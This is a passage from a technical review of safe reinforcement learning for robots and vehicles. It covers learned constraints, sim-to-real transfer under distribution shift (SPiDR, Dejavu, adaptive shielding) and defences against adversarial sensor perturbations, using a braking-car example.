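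Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated mazes. They compared the learned forbidden regions with the true ones by dividing the area of their overlap by the total area they covered together. Their method scored 0.707 on average, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also received potentially unsafe data. On five simulated robots, policies that used the learned constraints committed 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than policies from the earlier method. For one four-legged robot, violating steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000. A one-legged robot was still far from safe, although its violating steps fell from 110.6 to 17.6 per 1,000.

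Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint without unsafe data, but they appear to have trained the final policies on a mixed data set from which they removed the transitions that the learned constraint classified as unsafe.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its method, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate how closely a state resembles the demonstrations, and lowers the value of actions in unfamiliar states. The table gives average reward and safety cost per episode; the human's cost was zero on every task.

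| Task | Unconstrained RL: reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost | Human: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals | 27.5, 49.2 | 5.3, 34.2 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8, 392.2 | 27.1, 29.3 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 19.5, 299.3 | −3.8, 70.1 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 1.5, 245.4 | −0.6, 57.2 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 93%, but every resulting cost still exceeds 25, the budget commonly used in these benchmarks. The human earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks without any violation, so safety did not make those tasks impossible. SafeQIL also explores during training, so the robot enters unsafe states even though the demonstrations contain none. Like the same researchers' earlier method in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), it produces only a policy, so an engineer has no explicit constraint to inspect or give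 to a shield.

### Rules inferred from real traffic

*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) infers driving rules from drone recordings of traffic. Its model gives each change of state a score φ, which is low for changes common in the recordings. A planner looks for trajectories with φ ≤ 0.05 that also meet handwritten limits: a speed of at most 13.9 m/s, an acceleration of at most 5 m/s² and at least 10 m to the vehicle in front.

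The DRIVE abstract reports a violation rate of 0.0% for the learned rules. This figure measures agreement with the model's own cost function, not safety. Three rival methods also scored 0.00% on the first test recording, so it doesn't distinguish DRIVE from them. On a second recording from the same data set, DRIVE's rate was 0.08%.

The handwritten distance rule is more informative. DRIVE violated it between 1.2% and 4.7% of the time, depending on the recording. Geng and colleagues label this constraint "collision", but a gap of less than 10 m is not a collision. They also state that DRIVE had the lowest average violation rate, but in their results table it ranks third of four methods on both recordings used for the comparison.

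A rule learned from common behaviour may include the faults in that behaviour. If most drivers in the recordings follow too closely, the model gives close following a low penalty.

### Written rules and learned rules

Anyone can read a written rule such as "gap ≥ 2 m", object to it and propose 3 m. Written rules also predict human judgments about as well as learned ones. On the driving preferences that Chang and colleagues used, a random forest (a standard machine-learning model) trained on human choices reached 82.3% and the rulebook reached 80.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The weakness of written rules is that they are incomplete. Chang and colleagues describe their list of 19 as the most extensive collection of formalised driving rules so far, but it has no rule about red lights.

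Constraints learned from demonstrations can capture habits that nobody thought to write down, such as slowing near a school gate. But because these constraints are inferred from data, the engineer can't easily tell whether a forbidden state is dangerous, merely unusual, or dangerous only for the demonstrator's vehicle.

A cautious way to combine them is to let learned rules add restrictions to the written ones but never remove any. A mistake in a learned rule then usually reduces performance rather than safety, unless the rule blocks the emergency action. DRIVE's handwritten limit of 5 m/s² would create this problem if it applied to the fallback controller, because a car at 13.9 m/s would need 19.3 m to stop on a dry road instead of 12.1 m. The fallback should therefore be exempt from rules about comfort and normal driving, whether handwritten or learned.

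## When the world differs from the training conditions

A rule such as "keep a gap of at least 2 m" doesn't change with the weather, but the calculation that enforces it depends on how well the car can brake. The conformal bound in the car example came from 99 test stops on dry and wet roads, and it put the deceleration at 5 m/s² or more. On ice, the car may manage only 2 m/s². It then needs about 56 m (15²/(2 × 2)) to stop from 15 m/s, but the switching rule lets the policy hold that speed until the gap is 23.5 m. If the car starts braking there, it hits the obstacle at 11.4 m/s.

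More test stops on dry and wet roads would not help, because they would contain no information about ice. Engineers can prepare for such a distribution shift during training, test a new policy on data from the real machine before using it, or let the system adjust while it operates. All three approaches require some assumption about the size or speed of the shift.

### Where shift comes from

Ice, worn brakes and a heavy load change the dynamics, meaning how the machine responds to a command. Fog changes the inputs, because the camera image is different even though the road and the brakes are the same. A brake test can reveal ice but not fog, and a better camera doesn't shorten the stopping distance on ice.

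People may also behave differently than they did in training. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh et al., 2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms as causes. A model that predicts pedestrians' movements well on a quiet street may underestimate how abruptly they change direction in a crowd.

Finally, the controller can cause a shift itself. This happened in the experiment with five learned filters, where a larger safety correction changed the states the car visited. Similarly, if a car in traffic starts leaving longer gaps, more drivers may move into them, and data from its earlier behaviour will then understate how often this happens. This kind of shift is hard to correct because any remedy that changes the controller can cause more of it.

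### Why an average over simulators can mislead

Domain randomisation is the usual way to prepare a policy for unknown dynamics. The engineer lists the uncertain quantities, such as friction, mass and motor strength, and draws many combinations of values. The policy trains in all the resulting simulators at once to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost within the budget.

That average, like the cost budget itself, can hide a dangerous case. A policy with a cost of 0 in three dry-road simulators and 80 in one wet-road simulator averages 20, which is within a budget of 25, but its cost is 80 if the real road is wet.

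A bias that all the simulators share causes a different problem, which a small example from As and colleagues illustrates. A machine makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two states. The first state earns a reward and incurs a cost at every step, and the second does neither. In every simulator, a bold action leads to the first state with a probability of 60%, and a cautious action does so with a probability of 50%. The real probabilities are 70% and 60%, and the budget allows at most 60%. Training chooses the bold action, which just meets the budget in simulation but exceeds it in reality. Reweighting the simulators doesn't help, because they all have the same error.

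Training on a wider range of simulators does not always solve the problem either. In a simulated racing task, As and colleagues varied a throttle parameter, first between 0.4 and 0.6 and eventually between 0.1 and 0.9. The policies still exceeded the budget in a more realistic test simulator. The training simulators left out the forces between tyres and ground, which may be why widening the throttle range was not enough.

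### SPiDR: a penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues developed, starts from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL·D/(1 − γ)

D is the average distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, over the states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation. L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. If γ = 0.99, L = 10 per metre and the simulators misplace the next state by 1 cm on average, the last term is 9.9. To guarantee a real cost of at most 25, training must keep the simulated cost below about 15.

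Nobody can calculate D without data from the real machine, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators in its place:

1. Draw a set of simulators with different parameters, and assign each one a group of n further simulators.
2. Run the current policy in each main simulator.
3. At every step, let the group predict the next state from the same state and action. Calculate v, the variance of these predictions, summed over the state variables.
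4. Replace the cost c with c + λv, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Train the policy on the new costs with any CMDP method.

For the car, suppose half the simulators have dry roads and half have wet ones. One step of full braking from 15 m/s leaves the car at 14.2 m/s on a dry road and 14.6 m/s on a wet one, so the variance of the speed is 0.04. Braking at 3 m/s² leaves it at 14.7 m/s on both, with no variance. The penalty therefore favours braking early and gently, which works on either surface. But on ice the car can't brake at 3 m/s², so every simulator's prediction for that action is wrong even though the variance is zero.

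The safety theorem by As and colleagues excludes this case by assumption. They prove that the trained policy meets the budget on the real machine if, for every state and action, the penalty is at least as large as the term for the true mismatch. To link the penalty to that mismatch, they assume that the real dynamics are within some distance ε of the simulators' average and that the simulators' predictions never coincide completely. They consider both assumptions mild, the first because engineers know their machines and the second because real systems are noisy. But engineers cannot confirm the value of ε through simulation alone.

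The variance is also an imperfect measure of disagreement, because it includes randomness that all the simulators share. In As and colleagues' two-action example, the simulators are identical, so the variance comes entirely from chance. If the two final states have the values 1 and 2, as in their proof, v is 0.24 for the bold action and 0.25 for the cautious one, so the penalty is slightly larger for the action that is safe in reality.

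### SPiDR on two real robots

In experiments by As and colleagues, SPiDR policies trained only in simulation controlled a remote-controlled racing car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, with a higher cost for harder collisions. The walking robot had to follow velocity commands, with a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint came too close to the end of its range.

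Each policy ran five times on the car or ten times on the walking robot. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation stayed within it in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machines. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the policies trained without the penalty drove faster and often overshot the goal.

On the walking robot, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. RAMU, a rival method designed to handle model errors, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The comparison overstates SPiDR's advantage because RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomisation. Combining the two methods might work better, according to As and colleagues. A policy that completes ten trials without a fall could also still have a fall rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

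A simpler alternative is to train with a smaller budget. As and colleagues tried this on the racing car and even set the budget to zero, but the cost on the real car remained too high. The training algorithm could not find a policy with zero cost in simulation. A smaller budget also applies the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR concentrates it where the simulators' predictions differ.

Having to tune λ weakens the claim that SPiDR needs no real data. The SPiDR paper recommends starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. The engineer then lowers λ in trials on the real machine until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe only if the starting value is large enough, and the engineer has to judge whether it is.

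Later work suggests that this judgement is difficult. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) applied SPiDR to three simulated tasks. The recommended starting values of λ were 7, 0.66 and 120, but after trial deployments they settled on 0.1, 0.1 and 5. With λ = 120, they found no policy that met the penalised constraint.

### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

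SPiDR's guarantee comes from its training procedure, but an operator needs to know whether a particular policy is safe on a particular machine. Running the policy to find out may be dangerous. If a safe policy already controls the machine, Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, uses recorded runs of that policy to estimate the cost of a candidate that has never run on the machine.

The estimate relies on importance weighting. Suppose the incumbent brakes early in 80% of approaches and late in 20%, while the candidate would do so in 60% and 40%. Early braking has an average cost of 1 and late braking 10. Dejavu multiplies the cost of each recorded early stop by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the cost of each late stop by 0.4/0.2, or 2. The weighted average is

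0.8 × 0.75 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 × 10 = 4.6,

which is exactly the candidate's expected cost. In a run with many decisions, the weight at each step is the product of all the ratios so far.

Because this calculation uses no simulated data, a poor simulator cannot make an unsafe candidate look safe, although it may produce many candidates that fail the test. Dejavu can test policies from any source, including SPiDR.

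### A bound that allows early stopping

An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid only if the number of runs is chosen in advance. If an engineer checks it after every batch and stops as soon as the candidate passes, an unsafe candidate gets many chances to pass by luck.

Dejavu uses a bound based on betting, which remains valid however often the engineer checks it. Let Y be the weighted cost of a run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital K of 1 and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. After each run, the capital becomes

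K × (1 + b(m − Y)),

where b is a stake chosen before the run. With m = 0.5 and b = 1, a run with Y = 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and one with Y = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the true average is at or above the limit, these bets are fair at best. The probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, even if the betting never ends. Dejavu can therefore approve the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 1/α.

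### One risk budget for all future updates

A machine may receive new policies for years, and the risks of each test add up, as a shield's tolerances add up over its decisions. Dejavu sets a total risk for the machine's lifetime and divides it among successive tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1.

When a candidate policy passes its test, Dejavu carries that test's risk allowance over to the next test. Otherwise, each test would get a smaller share of the lifetime total, and later candidates would be increasingly hard to approve. The proof still holds because an allowance is used up only if the approved policy is unsafe. After a long series of approvals, each test has an allowance of about 65% of the lifetime total. When a candidate fails, Dejavu keeps the recorded runs to test the next one, because the incumbent policy has not changed.

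Tangri and Calliess set the lifetime risk to 7.5% and allowed another 2.5% for the possibility that the first incumbent is unsafe, so the probability that any deployed policy ever exceeds the limit is at most 10%. As with any cost budget, the limit applies only to an average.

### How much data the test needs

The main drawback is the amount of data required. One of Tangri and Calliess's tasks is HalfCheetahVelocity, in which a simulated two-legged runner must stay below a set speed. The cost limit is 5, but the weighted cost of a run could in theory reach 272, so the limit on the 0-to-1 scale is only 0.018. Even with the largest permitted stake, a run with zero cost increases the capital by less than 1%. The first test needs a capital of 53, which takes at least 427 zero-cost runs of 1,000 steps each. According to Tangri and Calliess's lower bound, a candidate with an average weighted cost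 of 3, well below the limit, needs at least 1,061 runs on average. That is more than the 1,024 new runs they allow for one test.

The table gives the data used over a whole series of tests, averaged over 20 repetitions. In PointGoal a robot drives to a goal among hazards, and in IcyLake it crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The last column is explained below.

| Task | Cost limit | Steps recorded | Steps available | Weight kept after clipping |
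|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 5 | 9.57 million | 10 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal | 8 | 8.65 million | 10 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 1 million | 0.98 |

A car that makes ten decisions a second would need 266 hours of driving to record 9.57 million steps. But the existing controller is doing useful work during that time, and recording it adds no risk.

On all three tasks, Dejavu stayed within its 10% risk allowance and earned more reward than SPiDR. A statistical test from 2015 was also safe but allowed almost no improvement with a similar amount of data. CPO, which trained directly on the target system, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. These results have not been confirmed on a physical robot. The "real" machine in the experiments was another simulator, with different motor strength, mass and damping for the two robots and more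 slipping on the lake.

### When the test fails

Dejavu works poorly if the candidate differs too much from the incumbent. If the incumbent never brakes late, its records contain no information about late braking. Even small differences compound over a long run, because each run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Ten steps with a ratio of 2 give a weight of 1,024, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalise candidates during training for departing from the incumbent, which also limits how much each update can improve on it.

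Tangri and Calliess also clip the weights, replacing any cumulative weight above 2.72 with 2.72. This keeps the estimate stable but biases it in the dangerous direction, because clipping can only lower the estimated cost. The proof assumes that no weight reaches that limit. To check this, they measure the fraction of the total weight that remains after clipping, which should be 1 if the assumption holds. In the experiments it was between 0.80 and 0.98, so the assumption failed on all three tasks.

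If only 80% of the weight remained at every step, the formula would allow clipping to underestimate the cost by up to 20, four times the HalfCheetahVelocity limit. The true error is probably much smaller, since that figure assumes the highest possible cost at every step. Still, the evidence for safety in that task is the measured cost of the deployed policies, not the theorem.

Dejavu also assumes that the real dynamics stay fixed and that the runs are independent. It can handle a gap of any size between the simulator and the machine, but it doesn't allow for a change in the machine or its surroundings. If the incumbent's runs come from summer, a candidate that passes the test may be unsafe in winter.

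### Estimating the dynamics during operation

A system that operates in changing conditions can try to measure them as it goes. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a shield for machines whose friction, mass or other physical properties vary and which cannot observe these properties directly. Before deployment, they train a set of neural networks g₁ to g_k as building blocks for many possible dynamics. During operation, the predicted next state is a weighted sum,

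w₁g₁(s, a) + … + w_k g_k(s, a),

and a least-squares fit to recent transitions determines the weights. The fit is quick because the networks themselves do not change. The policy receives the weights as additional inputs, so it can adapt without retraining. The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts their consequences, adds a conformal error margin and rejects those that look unsafe.

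Suppose one building block represents full braking on a dry road, which takes 0.8 m/s off the car's speed in one step. If the car loses only 0.2 m/s, the fitted weight is 0.25 and the deceleration is 2 m/s². The shield now calculates that the car needs 56 m to stop.

But the car has to brake hard to get this information. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² works equally well on ice and on a dry road, so it doesn't show which surface the car is on. Braking hard for a moment 80 m from the obstacle would reveal the ice in time. If the car first brakes hard at 23.5 m, the estimate will be correct but will come too late.

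Kwon and colleagues assume that the hidden property stays constant during an episode, which limits how fast conditions may change. If the car drives from a dry road onto ice, the transitions from the dry road distort the fit. With equal numbers of hard-braking steps from each surface, the estimated deceleration is 5 m/s², which is wrong for both. The method does not need a fixed limit on the size of the shift, but the building blocks must be able to represent the new dynamics.

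Kwon and colleagues report that their method balanced reward and safety better than rival methods in simulated Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including when hidden properties fell outside the training range. Their theory relates prediction errors to the long-run average cost per step, so, like a cost budget, it does not rule out a serious failure when a system first meets new conditions, such as an icy road.

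### Enlarging the margin for an assumed shift

Ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee when conditions change. Robust conformal prediction keeps the guarantee for shifts up to a chosen size by widening the margin. Rahaman and colleagues use this method to plan a path among moving agents, such as pedestrians and other cars, whose behaviour may differ from the calibration data.

One way to measure the shift is by the most that any prediction error can grow and the share of cases that can change arbitrarily. For the car, an engineer might allow for deceleration falling by up to 1 m/s² on any road and for 3% of stops being completely different. To keep the total error rate at 5%, the engineer can then let only 2% of the original stops miss the bound. With 99 tests, the bound is the second-smallest deceleration minus 1 m/s². If the second-smallest is 4.4 m/s², the bound is 3.4 m/s² and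 the car must allow 33 m to stop, instead of 22.5 m.

This margin still doesn't make the car safe on ice, because the 95% is again an average over all stops, and the 5% it misses may include every icy stop. Allowing for a small share of unusual cases doesn't help on a day when all the roads are icy. The engineer would have to lower the original bound from 5 to 2 m/s², and the car would then allow 56 m to stop on every road, including dry ones.

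Rahaman and colleagues reduce this excess caution by using an observable condition, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to produce synthetic data on how the other agents behave at different densities. During operation, the planner measures the current density, generates matching data and calibrates its predictions on that data. The extra margin then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic data and reality, rather than the full difference between a quiet street and a crowded one.

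The largest scaled prediction error in each run also serves as that run's single calibration score. The resulting margin covers all agents and time steps in a run at once, so the risk doesn't accumulate from step to step. Adaptive conformal inference, by contrast, needs no assumed r but controls only the long-run error rate.

In simulations with moving agents, Rahaman and colleagues achieved the required coverage under several kinds of shift, with fewer safety violations than a planner calibrated once in advance. The guarantee holds only if the measured quantity captures what has changed and r is at least as large as the remaining error. Measuring traffic density, for example, may not be enough if pedestrians also react differently because the car has started to brake earlier. Again, only data from the new conditions can confirm the value of r.

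### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

If nobody can estimate the size of the shift, a filter can add unfamiliar states to the set it must avoid. It might classify a state as unfamiliar when the variance of a Gaussian process or the disagreement within an ensemble exceeds a threshold. The same backward calculation that finds unavoidable collisions can then find the states from which the system can no longer avoid entering an unfamiliar one.

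This removes the need for a numerical limit on the shift, but it works only if the uncertainty estimate rises when conditions are new. If the car's state includes only speed and gap, the estimate for 15 m/s at 40 m is the same on ice as on a dry road. An ensemble that receives camera images is more likely to detect the difference, although its networks may still all predict the same wrong deceleration.

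The change must also leave some familiar states within the system's reach. A car can stop before it enters a flooded street. But if snow has fallen on every road, no such state remains, and the filter can only hand control to the fallback controller, which now needs 56 m to stop the car.

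## When observations are deliberately disturbed

When distribution shift affects the dynamics, as on ice, the car measures its speed and gap correctly, but its model of the brakes is wrong. Someone may instead tamper with the gap reading while the brakes work exactly as the model assumes.

### The state-adversarial model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised this threat as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the machine is in state s, an adversary picks the observation ν(s) that the policy receives from a set B(s). The policy acts on ν(s), but the machine's next state depends on that action and the true state s. B(s) usually contains every observation within a distance ε of s, which in many papers means that no single number in the observation may change by more than ε.

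Random noise is much less dangerous than an adversarial disturbance of the same size. Suppose each gap reading has a random error of up to 2.5 m in either direction. If the car corrects ten readings for its own motion and averages them, the typical error falls to about 0.5 m. An adversary can overstate all ten by 2.5 m, which leaves the average 2.5 m too high. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about partially observable models, which assign fixed probabilities to observation errors and so cannot represent an adversary who always picks the worst error.

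Some standard results for MDPs no longer hold when an adversary disturbs the observations. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best policy for the ordinary MDP earns nothing under attack, while choosing actions at random still earns some reward. They also prove that under attack there may be no policy that is best in every state.

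### Why ordinary calibration does not cover it

Suppose that in tests with an undisturbed sensor, 95% of readings overstate the gap by less than 0.5 m. That figure describes how often larger errors occur without interference. An adversary can make every reading exceed that bound, or only the few readings just before the car has to brake.

Shields that allow for perception errors have the same limit. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to form a set of states that probably contains the true one, and permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead estimates intervals for perception error rates from labelled data. Its guarantee requires the true rates to lie inside those intervals, and an attacker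 can change the rates.

Robust conformal prediction, which widens the margin to allow for an assumed shift, also covers an adversary if the designer limits the size of the disturbance. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses it to allow for pedestrians who react to a change in a car's policy. For the gap sensor, adding the ordinary margin of 0.5 m to a deliberate overstatement of the gap by up to 2.5 m gives a total margin of 3 m.

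### Unsafe behaviour with a good score

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested policies that had learned to stay within a cost budget. The table shows the results for six simulated tasks, first with correct observations and then under one of the two most damaging kinds of perturbation. The perturbation changed each number in the observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

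| Task | Reward, correct | Reward, perturbed | Cost, correct | Cost, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, run | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 79 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Four-legged robot, circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

In four of the six tasks, both reward and cost rose, cost sharply, so an operator watching for falling reward would have missed the problem. A policy that earns more reward than the best policy within the cost budget must be exceeding that budget, so an unexpected rise in reward may be a warning. In the car example, an overstated gap leads the policy to hold its speed for longer, which earns more reward until the car crashes.

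Monitoring the cost is better only if the monitor's data can be trusted. Liu and colleagues could read the true state from the simulator, but a monitor on board the car that used the false gap reading would also record a safe distance.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern more recently. In a driving simulator, the average cost per episode, which counted time steps above the speed limit, rose from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. The paper also shows that total cost can mislead. As the perturbations of a simulated drone grew, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, and these shorter episodes lowered the total cost even though violations per step nearly tripled.

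Fan and colleagues then tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its policy had been trained on the robot itself, with a limit on how often the robot could exceed a set speed. Under deliberate perturbations, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It never left in five runs with random perturbations of the same size or in 20 runs with none. Five runs are few, but the results were similar in a second test, which used perturbations twice as large and computed the deliberate ones with access to the policy's network. The robot left the track in all nine runs with deliberate perturbations and in none of the nine with random ones. Testing a controller with random sensor noise is therefore a poor guide to its worst case.

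### A shield that reads the same sensor

A shield does not help if it relies on the same false reading. If the gap reading is correct and the conformal bound for the car's brakes is 5 m/s², the car must brake once the gap falls below 24 m.

If the sensor overstates the gap by 3 m, the shield reads a true gap of 22.0 m as 25.0 m. It calculates that the car could brake one step later and still stop 1.0 m short of the obstacle, so it lets the policy continue. The car starts braking with a true gap of 20.5 m and hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s. The fallback still works, since full braking needs no gap measurement, but the shield triggers it too late. A fallback that steers around obstacles would also use the false position to choose its path.

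If engineers know that the sensor overstates the gap by at most 3 m, they can restore the original guarantee by making the car brake when the measured gap falls below 27 m instead of 24 m. When the sensor is correct, the car brakes 3 m earlier than it needs to.

The margin must cover every measurement that an attacker might change. If the attacker can also understate the speed by 1 m/s, a car measured at 15 m/s could be travelling at 16 m/s. Its stopping distance is then 25.6 m and it covers another 1.6 m in one step, so it must brake at a measured gap of 30.2 m. If the attacker can make the sensor report any gap, no margin is large enough.

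### Training a policy to resist

Adversarial training exposes the policy to perturbed observations while it learns. Liu and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within its budget under the most harmful permitted perturbation, it does so under all others. But training can only approximate that perturbation, so the theorem does not certify the finished network. In their tests, adversarial training reduced the car's cost in the running task from 184 to almost zero, but its reward with correct observations fell from 561 to about 500. In the circling task, the reward fell from 447 to about 270.

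The other common approach is regularisation, which adds a penalty during training if similar observations lead to very different actions. For the car, the braking command should change only slightly between readings of 24 m and 26.5 m. Such a policy has to start braking gently from further away, so it earns somewhat less reward.

Zhang and colleagues derived a bound on how much reward a smooth policy can lose under attack. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct its constant and obtain

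lost return ≤ 2·R_max/(1 − γ)² · D.

R_max is the largest possible absolute reward at one step. D is the largest change the adversary can make to the probability of any set of actions, averaged over the states that the policy visits. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is 20,000. Discounted returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200, and the bound is informative only if D is below 1%. The bound is a good reason to train smooth policies, but the number it gives is rarely useful.

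The bound also concerns reward. Liu and colleagues derive a similar one for cost. This bound grows with ε, with how sharply the policy reacts to a change in its observation, and with the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. The last of these is a reason to keep some distance from hazards.

The weight of the smoothness penalty is usually chosen by trial and error. Andam and colleagues treat it as a Lagrange multiplier instead, so training adjusts it.

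### Which defences helped in 2026

Fan and colleagues attacked six defended policies released by Liu and colleagues, three from each approach. The table gives the average cost per episode when the attack could change each number in the observation by up to 0.10.

| Defence | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training, three versions | 65.1 to 71.9 | 29.1 to 46.7 | 108.2 to 259.2 |
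| Regularisation, three versions | 0.8 to 56.1 | 9.9 to 15.3 | 0.0 to 28.6 |

Regularisation reduced the cost on every task, leaving aside one version's result on the drone's running task, where it had learned almost nothing. It also reduced performance. On that task, the reward with correct observations fell from 1,137 to 553. Adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. All three versions did worse than no defence on the drone's running task, but they had worked well against random perturbations on the car task, where their cost was between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the undefended policy.

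This reverses the result of Liu and colleagues, who found that adversarial training worked best and that regularised policies remained unsafe in most tasks. A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues tested their policies against the kinds of perturbation used in training, while Fan and colleagues tested theirs against a new kind. The perturbations in the table are also two to four times larger than in the earlier paper, but that applies to both defences. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained policy per defence and task, so testing more policies could change the ranking again.

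Slower driving also kept cost down. Car policies trained with FOCOPS, a trust-region method, were slower and had zero cost at perturbations of up to 0.10. At 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy.

*TCRL* (2026) trains constrained policies against perturbations that are linked from one step to the next, and reports that the policies also stay safe when the perturbations are independent. Fan and colleagues' results are a reason to test such a policy against attacks its developers did not design.

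### Certified bounds

A certificate replaces tests against particular attacks with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size. One method calculates upper and lower limits on a network's output for all observations within ε of the one received. If the limits show that the car will brake at between 4.6 and 5.4 m/s² for any permitted gap reading, an engineer can check whether 4.6 m/s² is enough. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews CARRL, a method that uses such limits to choose the action with the best guaranteed value. This certifies one decision but not a whole run, because each altered action changes the states that follow.

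Policy smoothing addresses whole runs by adding random noise to the observations on purpose. The noise hides small perturbations, because the policy would often have received similar readings anyway. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an adversary shifts one reading by ε, the probability of any outcome changes by at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2.5 m, a shift of 0.25 m changes the car's collision probability by at most 4 percentage points, and a shift of 2.5 m by at most 38.

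*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) limits the square root of the sum of the squared perturbations over a whole run. Overstating the gap by 2.5 m at each of 100 steps uses 25 m of that limit. Noise large enough to hide a perturbation of 25 m would make the gap sensor useless.

Li and colleagues note that most certificates give a lower bound on expected reward, which can hide rare disasters. They extend the method to a score that penalises variable results, but they derive it assuming that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. In their tests, making training more cautious first raised the guaranteed score, then lowered it because the policies became too conservative.

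### Independent sensors

If an attacker can falsify one sensor completely, the system needs another source of information. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, assume that at most s of a machine's p measurements are false, without knowing which. At each step, their filter

1. takes every possible group of p − s measurements,
2. uses the equations of motion to find the states that fit the group's recent readings, allowing for bounded noise,
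3. discards any group whose readings contradict one another, and
4. permits only actions that are safe for all the remaining states.

If one sensor reads a gap of 24 m and another reads 27 m, either could be right, so the car has to act as if the gap were 24 m. If a third sensor also reads 24 m, and at most one of the three readings is false, the gap can't be 27 m.

Tan and colleagues tested this on a real drone that had to stay inside a square 6 m wide. With an ordinary safety filter, three of four kinds of false position reading made the drone leave the square. With the new filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed inside, although it flew more cautiously in one case. The second set of readings was a copy of the first, which the researchers then altered, so the test does not show how two physically separate sensors would behave.

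The proof assumes that there is always an action that is safe for every plausible state, which is hard to verify. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that under some attacks no control action can guarantee safety. Their drone stops in mid-air when the filter finds no solution. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to nonlinear systems and tests it in simulation.

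Redundant sensors help only if one attack cannot reach them all. Two GPS receivers can both accept the same false signal, and compromised software can alter the data from two separate sensors if both send their data through it.

### How realistic the threat is

Sensor attacks also happen outside simulators. Tan and colleagues cite Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 drone, in which false GPS signals are believed to have played a part, and laboratory work in which sound altered motion sensor readings. Attackers can also enter through device drivers or internal communication links. Keeping the policy secret is not enough protection, because Fan and colleagues needed only recorded runs, not access to the policy network, in their main robot test. Adding errors to such recordings before release reduced the harm in some of their simulated tasks and increased it in others.

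But in that test, Fan and colleagues put the attacker inside the robot's perception software, reading every observation and altering the numbers that reached the policy. They did not try to deceive the camera from outside. Someone with that much access to a real robot might be able to command the motors directly, and a robust policy would then make no difference. An attacker outside the machine rarely has such fine control. False GPS signals, for example, may shift the apparent position by far more than the small ε in these studies. The model can therefore overestimate an attacker's precision and underestimate the size of the error. Tan and colleagues give examples of attacks but no figures on how often they occur.

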